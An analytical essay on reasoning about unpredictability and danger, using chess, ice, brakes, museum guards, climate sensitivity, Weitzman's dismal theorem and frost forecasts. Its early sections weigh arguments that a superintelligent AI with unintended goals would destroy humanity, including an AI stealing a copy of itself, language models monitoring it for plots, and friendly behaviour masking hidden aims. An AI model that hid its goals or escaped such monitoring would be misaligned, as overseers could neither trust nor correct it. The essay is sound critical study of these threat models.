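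The friend's wishes matter as much as his skill. If he secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss the flight, his skill and local knowledge would make arriving on time less likely. What a passenger should infer from a surprising turn also depends on the driver's aims. When the car turns into an unlit alley, a passenger who trusts the driver concludes that there is a short cut, while a kidnapped passenger has reason to be more frightened. Both conclusions are stronger if the driver is more capable. We usually need separate evidence about someone's aims, though not in chess, where the rules make the players opponents.

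Two comments on Yudkowsky's essay help to show how such predictions work. One compares the driver to a thermostat. We can't say when it will turn on the heating, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but we know roughly what the temperature will be because the thermostat adjusts the heating to keep it there. The other comment replies to someone who had asked whether gravity is a genius, since we can't calculate a pinball's path but know that it will end up in the hole. The commenter said that the chances of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, but that to predict Kasparov will win, we need to know that he is trying to win as well as the chances of each move.

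If an agent's unpredictable actions keep having the same consequence, that consequence may well be its goal, and we can expect it to happen again. We can also recognise an agent's ability without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. They can guess that the cables carry power efficiently and that somebody very intelligent designed them, without knowing what the power is for. They would then know that the builders could probably do a great deal of harm or good, but not which to expect.

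### Easy calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on this kind of prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI much more intelligent than humanity would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. They think this outcome is an "easy call", but they don't claim to know when or how it would happen, which they consider "hard calls".

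In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their two main illustrations. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it drops into hot water, but the ice will melt. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick for tomorrow's lottery or which will come up, but we can predict that your ticket won't win. If one ticket in ten million wins, that prediction has a 99.99999% chance of being right. We can calculate this by counting tickets because each has the same chance of winning, which isn't true of an AI's possible goals.

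On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* applies the same idea to AI, using a newer chess program, Stockfish, in place of Deep Blue. It concludes that the more intelligent an AI is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal, whatever that is.

Critics have objected that this reverses how forecasting ordinarily works. Forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they go. The weather is easier to predict three days ahead than ten, and someone who can't predict what will happen next year would seem poorly placed to predict the eventual outcome.

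Some questions are easier to answer about a later time than an earlier one. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say whether it will have decayed a minute from now. An hour from now it almost certainly will have, because its chance of surviving 60 half-lives is less than one in a billion billion. This is a better example than the one people often use to defend easy calls, which is that we can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. That comparison is weak because a climate forecast is about averages and a weather forecast is about a particular day. The climate of 2100 is generally harder to forecast than the climate of 2040.

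So neither side can appeal to a general rule, because some processes spread outcomes apart and others bring them together. If a man tosses a coin before each step to decide whether to move one metre left or right, the standard deviation of his position is 10 metres after 100 steps and 100 metres after 10,000. But a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Anyone who makes an easy call has to say what makes the different paths lead to the same outcome. For the ice it is the flow of heat from the water, and for the drive to the airport it is the friend's wish and ability to get there.

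We can also ask what the same theory predicts will happen before the final outcome. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but she can usually say where it will be next month. Someone who is sure that ice will melt also expects it to be smaller after five minutes. It is fair to ask people who expect an AI disaster for such predictions, though not for a prediction of every event before it. A lack of early signs doesn't refute a confident prediction of the outcome, since we can be confident that a lottery ticket will lose even though nothing before the draw shows it. But without early signs, the prediction is supported only by the evidence there was at the start.

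### What the easy call about AI requires

Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out three claims on which the book's prediction depends. The first two, about the AI's aims, are that it will end up with goals its makers didn't intend and that it will achieve those goals best in a world without thriving human beings. The third, about its ability, is that it will be able to bring such a world about, whatever reasonable precautions people have taken.

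Many readers accept the claim about ability and doubt the ones about aims. Quirk agrees that artificial minds will greatly exceed ours and that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to do so, or that it would refuse to serve its makers. Suppose that such an AI would have a 95% chance of succeeding if it tried to destroy us. Then nearly everything depends on how likely it is to try:

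| Chance that it tries | Chance that it destroys us |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 85.5% |

Quirk thinks it makes no practical difference whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%, because people shouldn't build the thing in any of these cases. That may be right, but it is a judgement about which risks are worth taking. For the prediction to be an easy call, the probability would have to be near the bottom of the table or beyond it. The reviewer in *Book Review* agrees with most of the book but would still put "probably" before "dies".

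Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendly behaviour is little evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it to behave that way and many different goals would produce the same behaviour. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the same argument could be made about anyone. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office may be generous or may be planning to poison everyone, but they say the suspicion of poisoning is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They are defending their own company's work against critics who say it will destroy the world.

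The cookies are about as probable on either theory, so they barely change the prior. We dismiss the poisoning theory because we know from long experience of colleagues that its prior is tiny. The parallel shows that a story about hidden motives isn't evidence for them, but it doesn't settle the two sides' disagreement over whether the prior for such motives is also tiny in a new kind of mind. Barnett and colleagues also count the ordinary good behaviour of current AI systems as evidence about those systems' aims, so part of the dispute is over how much such behaviour can reveal.

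The claim about ability has critics too. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. He says that tighter security could stop an AI from stealing a copy of itself, that cheap language models could read its messages for signs of a plot, and that there may be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of which might oppose it. He also thinks society may react to smaller disasters before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people won't know how to keep the other AI agents on our side either, and that humanity is bad at responding to shocks. Kraus thinks the first answer assumes that alignment is as hard as they say, and that the second would need a book of its own.

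The rules of chess specify that there are exactly two players, that one wins only if the other loses, and what counts as checkmate. The comparison with Stockfish therefore can't settle how many sides there are with AI or whether their interests conflict, and we would have to establish both first. It's also unclear what "winning" would mean, since an AI might end up richer and more powerful than any country without killing anyone.

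Well-founded easy calls can also be wrong. When a plane broke up in the air in 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović was dead, but she survived. Yudkowsky and Soares mention her case as a reason for hope.

### When unpredictability is a warning sign

So far we have used what we know about a source to interpret its unpredictable behaviour, but sometimes the behaviour is also evidence about the source. Unpredictability is evidence of danger when it is more common among dangerous things than among harmless ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio above 1.

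Suppose that one car in 100 has faulty brakes, and that 60% of faulty brakes respond erratically to the pedal but only 2% of sound ones do. An erratic response is then 30 times as likely with faulty brakes as with sound ones, so a driver who notices one should raise the odds of a fault from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of about 23%. If a car with faulty brakes does an average of $5,000 of damage a year and we ignore other accidents, the driver's expected harm rises from $50 to about $1,160 a year.

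Nobody in the audience can predict a jazz pianist's next phrase. A very few pianists may be violent, but there is no reason to think that violent pianists improvise more than peaceful ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and the improvisation should not make a listener feel any less safe.

The difference comes from what we know about brakes and pianists. Engineers design brakes to respond the same way every time, so erratic brakes have probably stopped working as designed. A pianist improvises because he is good at it. Drivers, footballers and market traders also adapt to their surroundings, so irregular behaviour is normal for them and may be a sign of skill.

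Unpredictability can even be reassuring. Suppose that half of the newcomers to a chess club are strong, and that 40% of the weak ones but only 4% of the strong ones play bizarre opening moves. A member who sees a newcomer play such a move should lower the probability that the newcomer is strong from 50% to about 9%. Surprising moves help distinguish weak players from strong ones here, unlike in the case of RandomBlue, which copied the strong player's move probabilities exactly.

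We need both percentages to calculate the ratio, and people often have only one. A crash investigator may report that 60% of brake failures followed erratic behaviour. If 60% of sound brakes behaved erratically too, the behaviour would be no evidence of a fault, but investigators who study only crashes don't have that second figure.

If Vinge is right that nobody can foresee the moves of something much more intelligent than themselves, then a superintelligence that wished us well would surprise us as often as one that didn't. Its surprising moves would therefore be almost no evidence of bad aims, with a likelihood ratio of about 1. They may be good evidence of ability, and a more able system could do more good or more harm. Erratic behaviour in a task that developers thought they had trained a system to do reliably, however, is evidence that the system lacks the intended aims, provided that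 systems with those aims behave erratically less often than systems without them.

### Putting separate reasons together

A single weak sign of danger seldom justifies much alarm, but several independent ones together can. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the prior odds by its likelihood ratio. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and two such pieces that each have a ratio of 5, the new odds are 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%. If the second piece merely repeats the first, the odds stay at 5 to 99, or about 5%.

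Suppose a garage services 10,000 cars, of which 100 have faulty brakes. Half of the faulty cars make a grinding noise, as do 10% of the others. Slow stopping occurs at the same rates in the two groups. Each sign is therefore five times as common in faulty cars as in the others, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Cars that show | Faulty | Sound | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the noise | 50 | 990 | 4.8% |
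| the noise and slow stopping, if independent | 25 | 99 | 20.2% |
| the noise, reported twice | 50 | 990 | 4.8% |

In the last row, the driver hears the noise and then a passenger mentions it. The passenger mentions it in every car where the driver hears it, so the remark doesn't rule out any fault-free cars. Checking for slow stopping, by contrast, rules out nine-tenths of the noisy fault-free cars and only half of the noisy faulty ones.

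Here, the two signs are independent if, among the faulty cars, noisy ones are no more likely to stop slowly than quiet ones, and the same is true among the cars without a fault. The signs can be independent in this sense even though 11.9% of noisy cars in the whole garage stop slowly, compared with 10.4% of all cars. That difference arises because a fault makes both signs more common.

The second sign adds less evidence when something other than a fault connects it to the first. Suppose wet weather makes good brakes grind and also lengthens their stopping distance, so that half of the grinding cars with good brakes stop slowly instead of a tenth. The two signs then pick out 25 faulty cars and 495 with good brakes, and the share of faulty cars is back at 4.8%. Although the driver noticed the two symptoms with different senses, she has no more reason to worry than if she had noticed only one.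 Many cases fall between this one and full independence. If the second sign is still twice as likely in a faulty car as in one with good brakes once we know about the first, the odds of a fault become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

To check whether two reasons for thinking something dangerous are independent, we can suppose that it is harmless and ask whether the first reason would still lead us to expect the second, then suppose that it is dangerous and ask the same question. If a car in good condition is noisy because of the rain, we should expect it to stop slowly too, so the noise and the slow stopping are not independent signs of a fault. We can also trace each reason back to its source. Two newspapers that report a weak bridge provide one piece of evidence if both rely on the same inspector, and close to two if each sent its own engineer. When several reviewers find the same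 book about AI persuasive, their agreement is some evidence that its arguments survive a careful reading, but it is much weaker evidence for the book's conclusion than if the same number of people had reached that conclusion from different evidence.

Unpredictability is particularly easy to count twice as evidence of danger. Someone might argue that a new machine is dangerous because nobody can predict what it will do, understand how it works, or show that it is safe. If she gives each reason a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplies them, a prior of 1% rises to about 7.5%. But the first and third reasons may simply follow from the second, as they would for a harmless machine that nobody understood. In that case, she can justify a single ratio of 2 at most, which gives a probability of about 2%. To justify a higher probability, she needs evidence from a different source, such as a record of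 injuries from similar machines or, for the farmer's shell, the explosive inside it.

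## What more unpredictability adds to a danger already expected

An old shell is dangerous whether or not anyone can predict when it will explode, but a farmer who has to live near it would probably still prefer one whose fuse he understood. Sometimes a given increase in unpredictability adds more harm when we already expect more harm, which is what should happen if unpredictability *compounds* a danger, as people often say it does. In other cases, the increase adds the same amount of harm whatever we expected, or makes us safer.

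### Defences that depend on foresight

Many threats do harm only if they get past some protection:

risk = chance that the threat arises × chance that the protection then fails

The guards at a museum stop nine out of ten gangs of thieves because they know how thieves usually work. Against a gang with an unfamiliar method, they fail 40% of the time instead of 10%. How much this matters depends on how likely a raid is:

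| Chance of a raid this year | Risk with familiar methods | Risk with unfamiliar methods | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 percentage points |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 15 percentage points |

Surprise multiplies the risk by four in both rows, but it adds 50 times as much risk in the second row because a raid is 50 times as likely there. If a successful raid costs $1 million, surprise adds $3,000 to the expected loss in the first row and $150,000 in the second. If nobody would raid the museum, surprise adds nothing.

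The failure rate in this formula must be the rate when the threat arises. A smoke alarm may work on 99 days out of 100 and still fail in half of all fires, because the fire burns through its wiring. The amount that surprise can add to the risk is also limited, since no defence fails more than 100% of the time. If the defences already fail 80% of the time, surprise can increase the risk by at most a quarter.

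Some defences don't depend on foresight. A seat belt works whether or not the driver saw the crash coming, and a vault that can withstand any tool a gang could carry will withstand an unpredictable gang. So unpredictability adds most to a danger when the defences work well, but only against what people expect.

People can sometimes make up for poor predictions by building stronger defences. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, give the example of dikes. If the sea were certain to rise by half a metre, raising the dikes by half a metre would keep the risk of flooding the same. But if half a metre is only the average forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the dikes must be raised by about a metre to keep the risk the same.

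A simpler case shows why. Suppose that each extra 30 cm of water makes floods ten times as frequent, and that the sea is equally likely to rise by 20 cm or 80 cm. If a town raises its dike by the average, 50 cm, it will have either a tenth as many floods as today or ten times as many, an average of about five times as many. To bring the average back to today's level, the town must raise the dike another 21 cm.

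### Spread around a threshold

Some disasters happen when a quantity passes a limit, as when a river rises above its banks. If the quantity has a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and the limit is *L*:

chance of disaster = 1 − Φ((*L* − *μ*)/*σ*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. Doubling the standard deviation halves the number of standard deviations between the average and the limit. With a limit of 2, this has the following effects:

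| Average | Chance of disaster if *σ* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 69.1% |

A wider spread makes disaster more likely when the average is 0, because most results are safe and more of them now cross the limit, but less likely when the average is 3, because most results are already disasters and more of them now become safe. An ice hockey team that is a goal down with a minute left will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Both teams become more likely to score, but the trailing team was going to lose anyway, and losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

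The effect of more unpredictability therefore depends on what "already expected" means. If there is a real but modest chance of disaster, a wider spread of outcomes makes disaster more likely, but if disaster is already probable, a wider spread makes it less likely. Both claims assume that the average outcome stays the same, so they don't apply to a car whose brakes become weaker as well as more erratic.

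Greater uncertainty about *climate sensitivity* can raise the chances of both very high and very low warming. Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its preindustrial level, and the best estimate is about 3°C. Lewandowsky and colleagues used a distribution with a long upper tail, kept the average at 3°C and raised the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C. The chance of more than 5°C of warming rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, and the chance of less than 2°C rose from 0.9% to 42.5%. Someone who cared only about staying below 2°C should therefore prefer the greater uncertainty.

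In a companion article, Lewandowsky and colleagues found that greater uncertainty makes efforts to limit warming more likely to miss a target such as 2°C. There is no conflict if those efforts would bring the average outcome below the target, because most possible outcomes are then below it and more spread moves some of them above it.

### Harm that grows faster than its cause

Counting only whether warming passes 2°C treats 3°C and 6°C as equally bad. In fact, economists generally expect each further degree to do more damage than the last. A function that rises ever more steeply in this way is *convex*, meaning that its graph curves upwards. *Jensen's inequality*, which the mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, says what happens when the input to such a function varies:

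average of *f*(*X*) > *f*(average of *X*)

This holds whenever *f* is strictly convex, *X* can take more than one value, and both averages are finite. Suppose that damage is the square of the warming. If warming is certain to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. An even chance of 1°C or 5°C has the same average warming, but the average damage is (1 + 25)/2 = 13 units. The average is higher because warming of 5°C instead of 3°C adds 16 units of damage, while warming of 1°C instead of 3°C removes only 8.

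For squared damage, the extra harm is exactly the square of the standard deviation:

expected damage = average² + standard deviation²

The average doesn't affect the second term, so spread adds the same amount to a small danger as to a large one. Other damage functions behave differently. In this table, *x* is the cause of the harm, and in the uncertain cases it is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below its average.

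| Damage | *x* is 3 | *x* is 1 or 5 | *x* is 10 | *x* is 8 or 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| *x*² | 9 | 13 | 100 | 104 |
| *x*³ | 27 | 63 | 1,000 | 1,120 |
| 2^*x* | 8 | 17 | 1,024 | 2,176 |

If damage is proportional to its cause, spread adds nothing. If damage is the square of its cause, spread adds 4 units to both dangers, which is 44% of the smaller one but only 4% of the larger. If damage is the cube of its cause, spread adds more units to the larger danger but a smaller percentage. The comparison with compound interest is exact only in the last row, where damage doubles with each step and spread multiplies both dangers by the same factor, 2.125.

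If harm levels off beyond some point, more variation can reduce the average harm. Once a dose of poison is lethal, doubling it does no further harm, so a group of people who are all due to receive slightly more than a lethal dose would be better off if the doses varied widely, because some would then fall below the lethal level. Similarly, the losing hockey team can benefit from riskier play because losing by more goals is no worse.

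Lewandowsky and colleagues ran a simulation in which damage was the square of climate sensitivity. When they raised the standard deviation of sensitivity from 0.5 to 2.5, average damage rose from 9.27 to 14.83 units. (The formula gives 9.25 and 15.25, and the simulated averages differ because of random sampling.) They argue that any convex damage function would give the same kind of result, so scientific uncertainty is a reason to worry more about climate change, although some people cite it as a reason to worry less.

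One possible objection is that economists discount future harm, so a larger harm that arrives later may count for less than a smaller one that arrives sooner. The reply is that a more sensitive climate also warms faster, so the larger damage would come sooner and discounting couldn't make it count for less than the smaller damage.

This is a strong argument as long as damage stays convex and the average stays the same. If damage is a share of the world's output, it can't stay convex indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%. In a function from the economist William Nordhaus's climate model, damage is 0.002388*T*²/(1 + 0.002388*T*²), where *T* is the warming in °C. This curve stops getting steeper at about 12°C, which is well above most forecasts.

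Research that reduces the uncertainty about warming reduces the expected damage only if someone acts differently because of it. Lewandowsky and colleagues also conclude that such research will reduce the expected damage from unchecked warming, but this doesn't follow. If a study will reveal whether warming will be 1°C or 5°C, and the two are equally likely, the damage will be either 1 unit or 25, so the expected damage before the study is still 13.

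### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that spread can increase expected harm without limit when losses have no known limit. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

Whether expected harm is finite depends on how fast probabilities fall compared with how fast harm grows as outcomes get worse. Suppose that disasters come in grades with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If each grade is 1.5 times as harmful as the one before, each adds three quarters as much to the expected harm as the last, and the total is finite. If each grade is twice as harmful as the one before, every grade adds the same amount, and the total is infinite.

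The race depends on the *tail* of the distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a *thin* tail, such as that of the normal distribution, probabilities fall exponentially or faster. In a *fat* tail they fall more slowly, in proportion to some power of the size of the outcome. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions for climate sensitivity that agree about the middle of the range:

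| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C, the two estimates differ by a factor of 20,000. Scientists have no past cases of this kind to show which estimate is right, and Weitzman calls any choice between them little more than conjecture.

Weitzman also gives a general reason to expect fat tails when we don't know how widely the results are spread. Suppose that a quantity has a normal distribution with an average of 0. If we are certain that its standard deviation is 1, the chance that it exceeds 6 is about one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, that rises to about one in 4,400, nearly all of it from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3. In Weitzman's model, people start with almost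 no idea of the standard deviation and must estimate it from a limited number of observations. The result is a *Student-t* distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails.

The theorem concerns how much people today should be willing to give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future, whatever the state of the world then. If *C* is future consumption as a multiple of today's, this amount is:

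*β* × average of *C*^−*η*

Here *β* is the weight they give to the future and *η* measures their aversion to risk. If *η* is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Weitzman assumes that the logarithm of *C* has the fat-tailed distribution. As the logarithm falls, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the average is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the average remains infinite after any finite number of them.

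To get finite figures, Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which everyone dies. He calculates the floor from *λ*, a figure for how much people value avoiding the catastrophe, and the floor approaches zero as *λ* increases without limit. According to the theorem, the value of a unit of future consumption then increases without limit too.

Weitzman doesn't know what *λ* should be. For a single human life, studies suggest roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption, but the survival of civilisation might be worth far more per head. If *η* is 2, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life when *λ* is 1,000, but only 33% when *λ* is 100. He thinks economists can't justify a precise policy when so much depends on a number as uncertain as *λ*.

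Weitzman takes the theorem to show that uncertainty about how a process works can always matter more than ordinary chance if losses are potentially unlimited. In such cases, the usual theory of expected utility explains why people might dislike unknown probabilities, without an extra rule like Ellsberg's. He calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" but doesn't claim to know how much caution it requires.

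The theorem assumes that consumption could fall almost to zero, so it doesn't derive danger from ignorance alone. Weitzman also uses other evidence to decide where the theorem matters most. He worries less about genetically modified crops because natural selection has already tested countless combinations of genes, and less about asteroids because astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have struck.

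He adds that a fat tail for temperature has little effect unless high temperatures do great damage. With the function from Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming would cost 19% of output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, output would then be 44 times today's level instead of 55 times, which does not sound like a catastrophe. Weitzman finds such a small loss implausible. He cites a study of heat stress which estimated that, after 11–12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where a person could die after about six hours of the worst heat. His argument depends on this independent evidence of danger.

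### Nordhaus's objection

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone don't make expected losses infinite. In his simplified model, the probability of a consumption level near *c* shrinks like *c*^*k* as *c* approaches zero, and a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows like *c*^−*η*. Their product is *c*^(*k* − *η*), and its total over consumption levels near zero is finite if *η* is less than *k* + 1. Expected losses are therefore infinite only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Weitzman's model avoids this condition because it puts the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total losses much more likely.

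To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at how often output per head collapsed in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Liberia's fell by 89% in ten years, mainly because of war. His estimates of *k* ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on which disasters he included. With a *k* of 3, the theorem would require an *η* of at least 4. Nordhaus considers that higher than people's choices normally suggest, and Weitzman himself uses 2.

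These figures are some evidence against a very fat tail, but they come from countries that collapsed while most of the world kept functioning. Liberia could still receive food and aid from abroad. If every country collapsed at once, none of them could. That has never happened, so we have no such case to use in estimating the tail.

Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as total consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy all consumption, even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks it is more realistic to treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as governments do with individual deaths.

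Nordhaus also objects that scientists can put an upper limit on climate sensitivity. Antarctic ice records about 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the ice record should exaggerate the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature. It therefore gives an upper limit, which he puts at roughly 12°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and a distribution that stops there has no infinite tail.

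Weitzman had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm the highest temperatures would do. Any cut-off replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the economist put it. This is a good answer if the cut-off is arbitrary, but a weaker one if the cut-off comes from evidence, as the limit from the ice does.

Nordhaus points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. Suppose the largest asteroids would cause unlimited harm and nobody could deflect them. The expected loss would be infinite whatever people did, so it would give them no reason to choose one plan over another. To decide how much to spend, we need to know how much each plan would reduce the harm. Nordhaus concludes that extreme events deserve careful attention, but that nobody has yet shown that they outweigh everything else in the case of climate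 change.

### Doubt about the rate of a hazard

So far, more uncertainty has usually made the outlook worse, unless disaster was already likely. It can also improve the outlook when we are estimating how long something will last.

Suppose that a danger has a 1% chance of destroying a town each year. The town's chance of surviving for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose that nobody knows the yearly chance, which is equally likely to be 0% or 2% and never changes. The average is still 1%, but the chance of surviving for a century is:

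½ × 1^100 + ½ × 0.98^100 ≈ 57%

This is because the town's chance of surviving for a century is a convex function of the yearly hazard. Lowering the hazard from 1% to 0% raises that chance by 63 percentage points, while raising the hazard from 1% to 2% lowers it by only 23 points. By Jensen's inequality, uncertainty about the hazard therefore raises the expected chance of survival, just as uncertainty about warming raised the expected damage.

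This doubt about the rate is different from variation in the hazard itself. If a coin toss each January set that year's hazard at either 0% or 2%, the town would have a 99% chance of surviving each year, whatever had happened before, and its chance of lasting a century would again be 37%.

| Yearly hazard | Survives 1 year | Survives 100 years | Survives 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
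| 0% or 2%, new toss every year | 99% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0% or 2%, one toss for all years | 99% | 57% | 50% |

In the last row, each year of survival is evidence that the hazard is zero. After 50 years, the probability that it is zero has risen from 50% to about 73%, so the chance of disaster in the next year has fallen from 1% to about 0.5%. In the other rows, the town learns nothing from surviving.

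Doubt about the hazard rate doesn't help if it raises the average. Someone who was sure the hazard was 1%, and now thinks it might be 1% or 3%, should think disaster more likely than before. The advantage is also limited to disasters that can happen only once. If floods can recur, the expected number in a century is one in every row of the table. With one toss for all years, the town will have either no floods or an average of two. If two floods do more than twice as much harm as one, the single toss leaves the town worse off.

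For a single event, disagreement between experts doesn't change the expected harm if it leaves their average estimate unchanged. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe experts who on average give a 20% chance that warming will pass some threshold. As the experts disagree more, the true chance becomes more likely to be much higher than 20%, but also more likely to be much lower. If half the experts say 0% and half say 40%, and we trust them equally, we should still put the chance at 20%.

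The survival calculation also applies to discounting, so uncertainty about the discount rate makes harm in the distant future count for more, just as uncertainty about a hazard makes a town more likely to survive that long. At a discount rate of 1% a year, $1 million of damage in 300 years counts as about $50,000 today, and at 5% it counts as less than 50 cents. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected figure is about $25,000. A known rate of 1.2% would give the same result, while the average rate of 3% would give only about $140. Weitzman points out that, when the rate is uncertain, the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest possible one.

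### When "compounds" is the right word

Unpredictability can make a danger worse without compounding it. With squared damage, for example, spread adds the same amount however bad the danger already was. "Compounds" is correct if the following conditions hold:

- There is independent evidence that the threat could arise and do harm. If the chance of a raid on the museum is zero, making the thieves less predictable leaves the risk at zero.
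- The unpredictability multiplies the chance or the size of the harm by roughly the same factor whether the danger is small or large. It does this when surprise defeats the same share of defences, or when harm doubles with each step.
- Other effects don't cancel the increase. A gang that nobody can predict may also be so disorganised that it seldom carries out a raid.
- The original estimate didn't already allow for the unpredictability.

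People can easily overlook the last condition. Suppose a security consultant puts the guards' failure rate at 40% because the local gang is unpredictable. The museum's director reads the report, remembers that surprise makes failure four times as likely, and multiplies the 40% by four. She will notice the mistake, because guards can't fail 160% of the time. If the consultant's figure had been 20%, she would have got 80%, and she couldn't have told from 80% alone that she had counted the same surprise twice.

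## What a prediction is worth

The farmer with the unexploded shell could pay for an X-ray of its fuse. If he will call the army whatever the X-ray shows, he should pay nothing for it. Decision theorists call the most he should pay the *value of information*, which is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. This value depends on how likely the harm already is, but not in the way people usually assume.

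### A frost forecast

Suppose that a frost tonight would kill $100 worth of seedlings, and that a grower can prevent this by renting a heater for $10. If *p* is the probability of frost, going without the heater costs her $100 × *p* on average, so she should rent it if *p* is above 10%. With a perfect forecast, she would rent it only on frosty nights, at an average cost of $10 × *p*. The forecast is worth the difference:

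value of a perfect forecast = (the lower of $100 × *p* and $10) − $10 × *p*

| Probability of frost | Best choice without a forecast | Expected cost | Expected cost with a forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no heater | $1 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 10% | either | $10 | $1 | $9 |
| 50% | heater | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| 90% | heater | $10 | $9 | $1 |

Up to a 10% chance of frost, each extra percentage point adds 90 cents to the value of the forecast. Beyond that, each point takes 10 cents away. When frost is 90% likely, the grower will rent the heater anyway, and a forecast can only save her the rent on the one night in ten that stays warm. So independent evidence of danger does make a prediction worth more, but only until the danger is great enough to make the decision a close one. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* (Delquié, 2008) proves under quite general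 conditions that information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between her options, and less the more strongly she prefers one of them.

A forecast isn't always worth more when frost is less predictable. Entropy is highest at a 50% chance of frost, where the forecast is worth $5. Entropy is the same at 10% and 90%, but the forecast is worth $9 at 10% and $1 at 90%. Greater potential harm doesn't always raise the forecast's value either. If the seedlings were worth $1,000, renting the heater and going without it would have equal expected costs at a 1% chance of frost, and a forecast would then be worth $9.90. At 50%, it would still be worth only $5, because the grower would rent the heater without a forecast, so a forecast could save only the rent.

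### An imperfect test

Most real tests make mistakes. Suppose that the grower has a cheap frost alarm that goes off before 90% of frosts, but also on 20% of the nights without one. If the chance of frost is 10%, then out of 1,000 nights:

- The alarm goes off on 270 nights, 90 with frost and 180 without. The chance of frost after an alarm is 1/3, so the expected damage is $33 and she should rent the heater.
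- It stays silent on 730 nights, 10 with frost and 720 without. The chance of frost is then 1.4%, so the expected damage is $1.37 and she should save her money.

She pays $2,700 in rent over the 1,000 nights and loses $1,000 worth of seedlings, an average of $3.70 a night. Without the alarm she would pay an average of $10, so the alarm is worth $6.30 a night.

If the chance of frost is only 1%, the alarm is worth nothing. Even when it goes off, the chance of frost is just 4.3%, and the expected damage of $4.35 doesn't justify a $10 heater. At 90% it is worth nothing for the opposite reason, because the chance of frost is still 53% when the alarm stays silent. The alarm can change her choice only if the prior is between about 2.4% and 47%. Outside that range, she shouldn't act on it at all, and she would lose money if she did:

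| Probability of frost | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the alarm if she uses it well | Value if she always obeys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.90 | $0 | −$1.17 |
| 10% | $9 | $6.30 | $6.30 |
| 50% | $5 | $0 | −$0.50 |
| 90% | $1 | $0 | −$7.30 |

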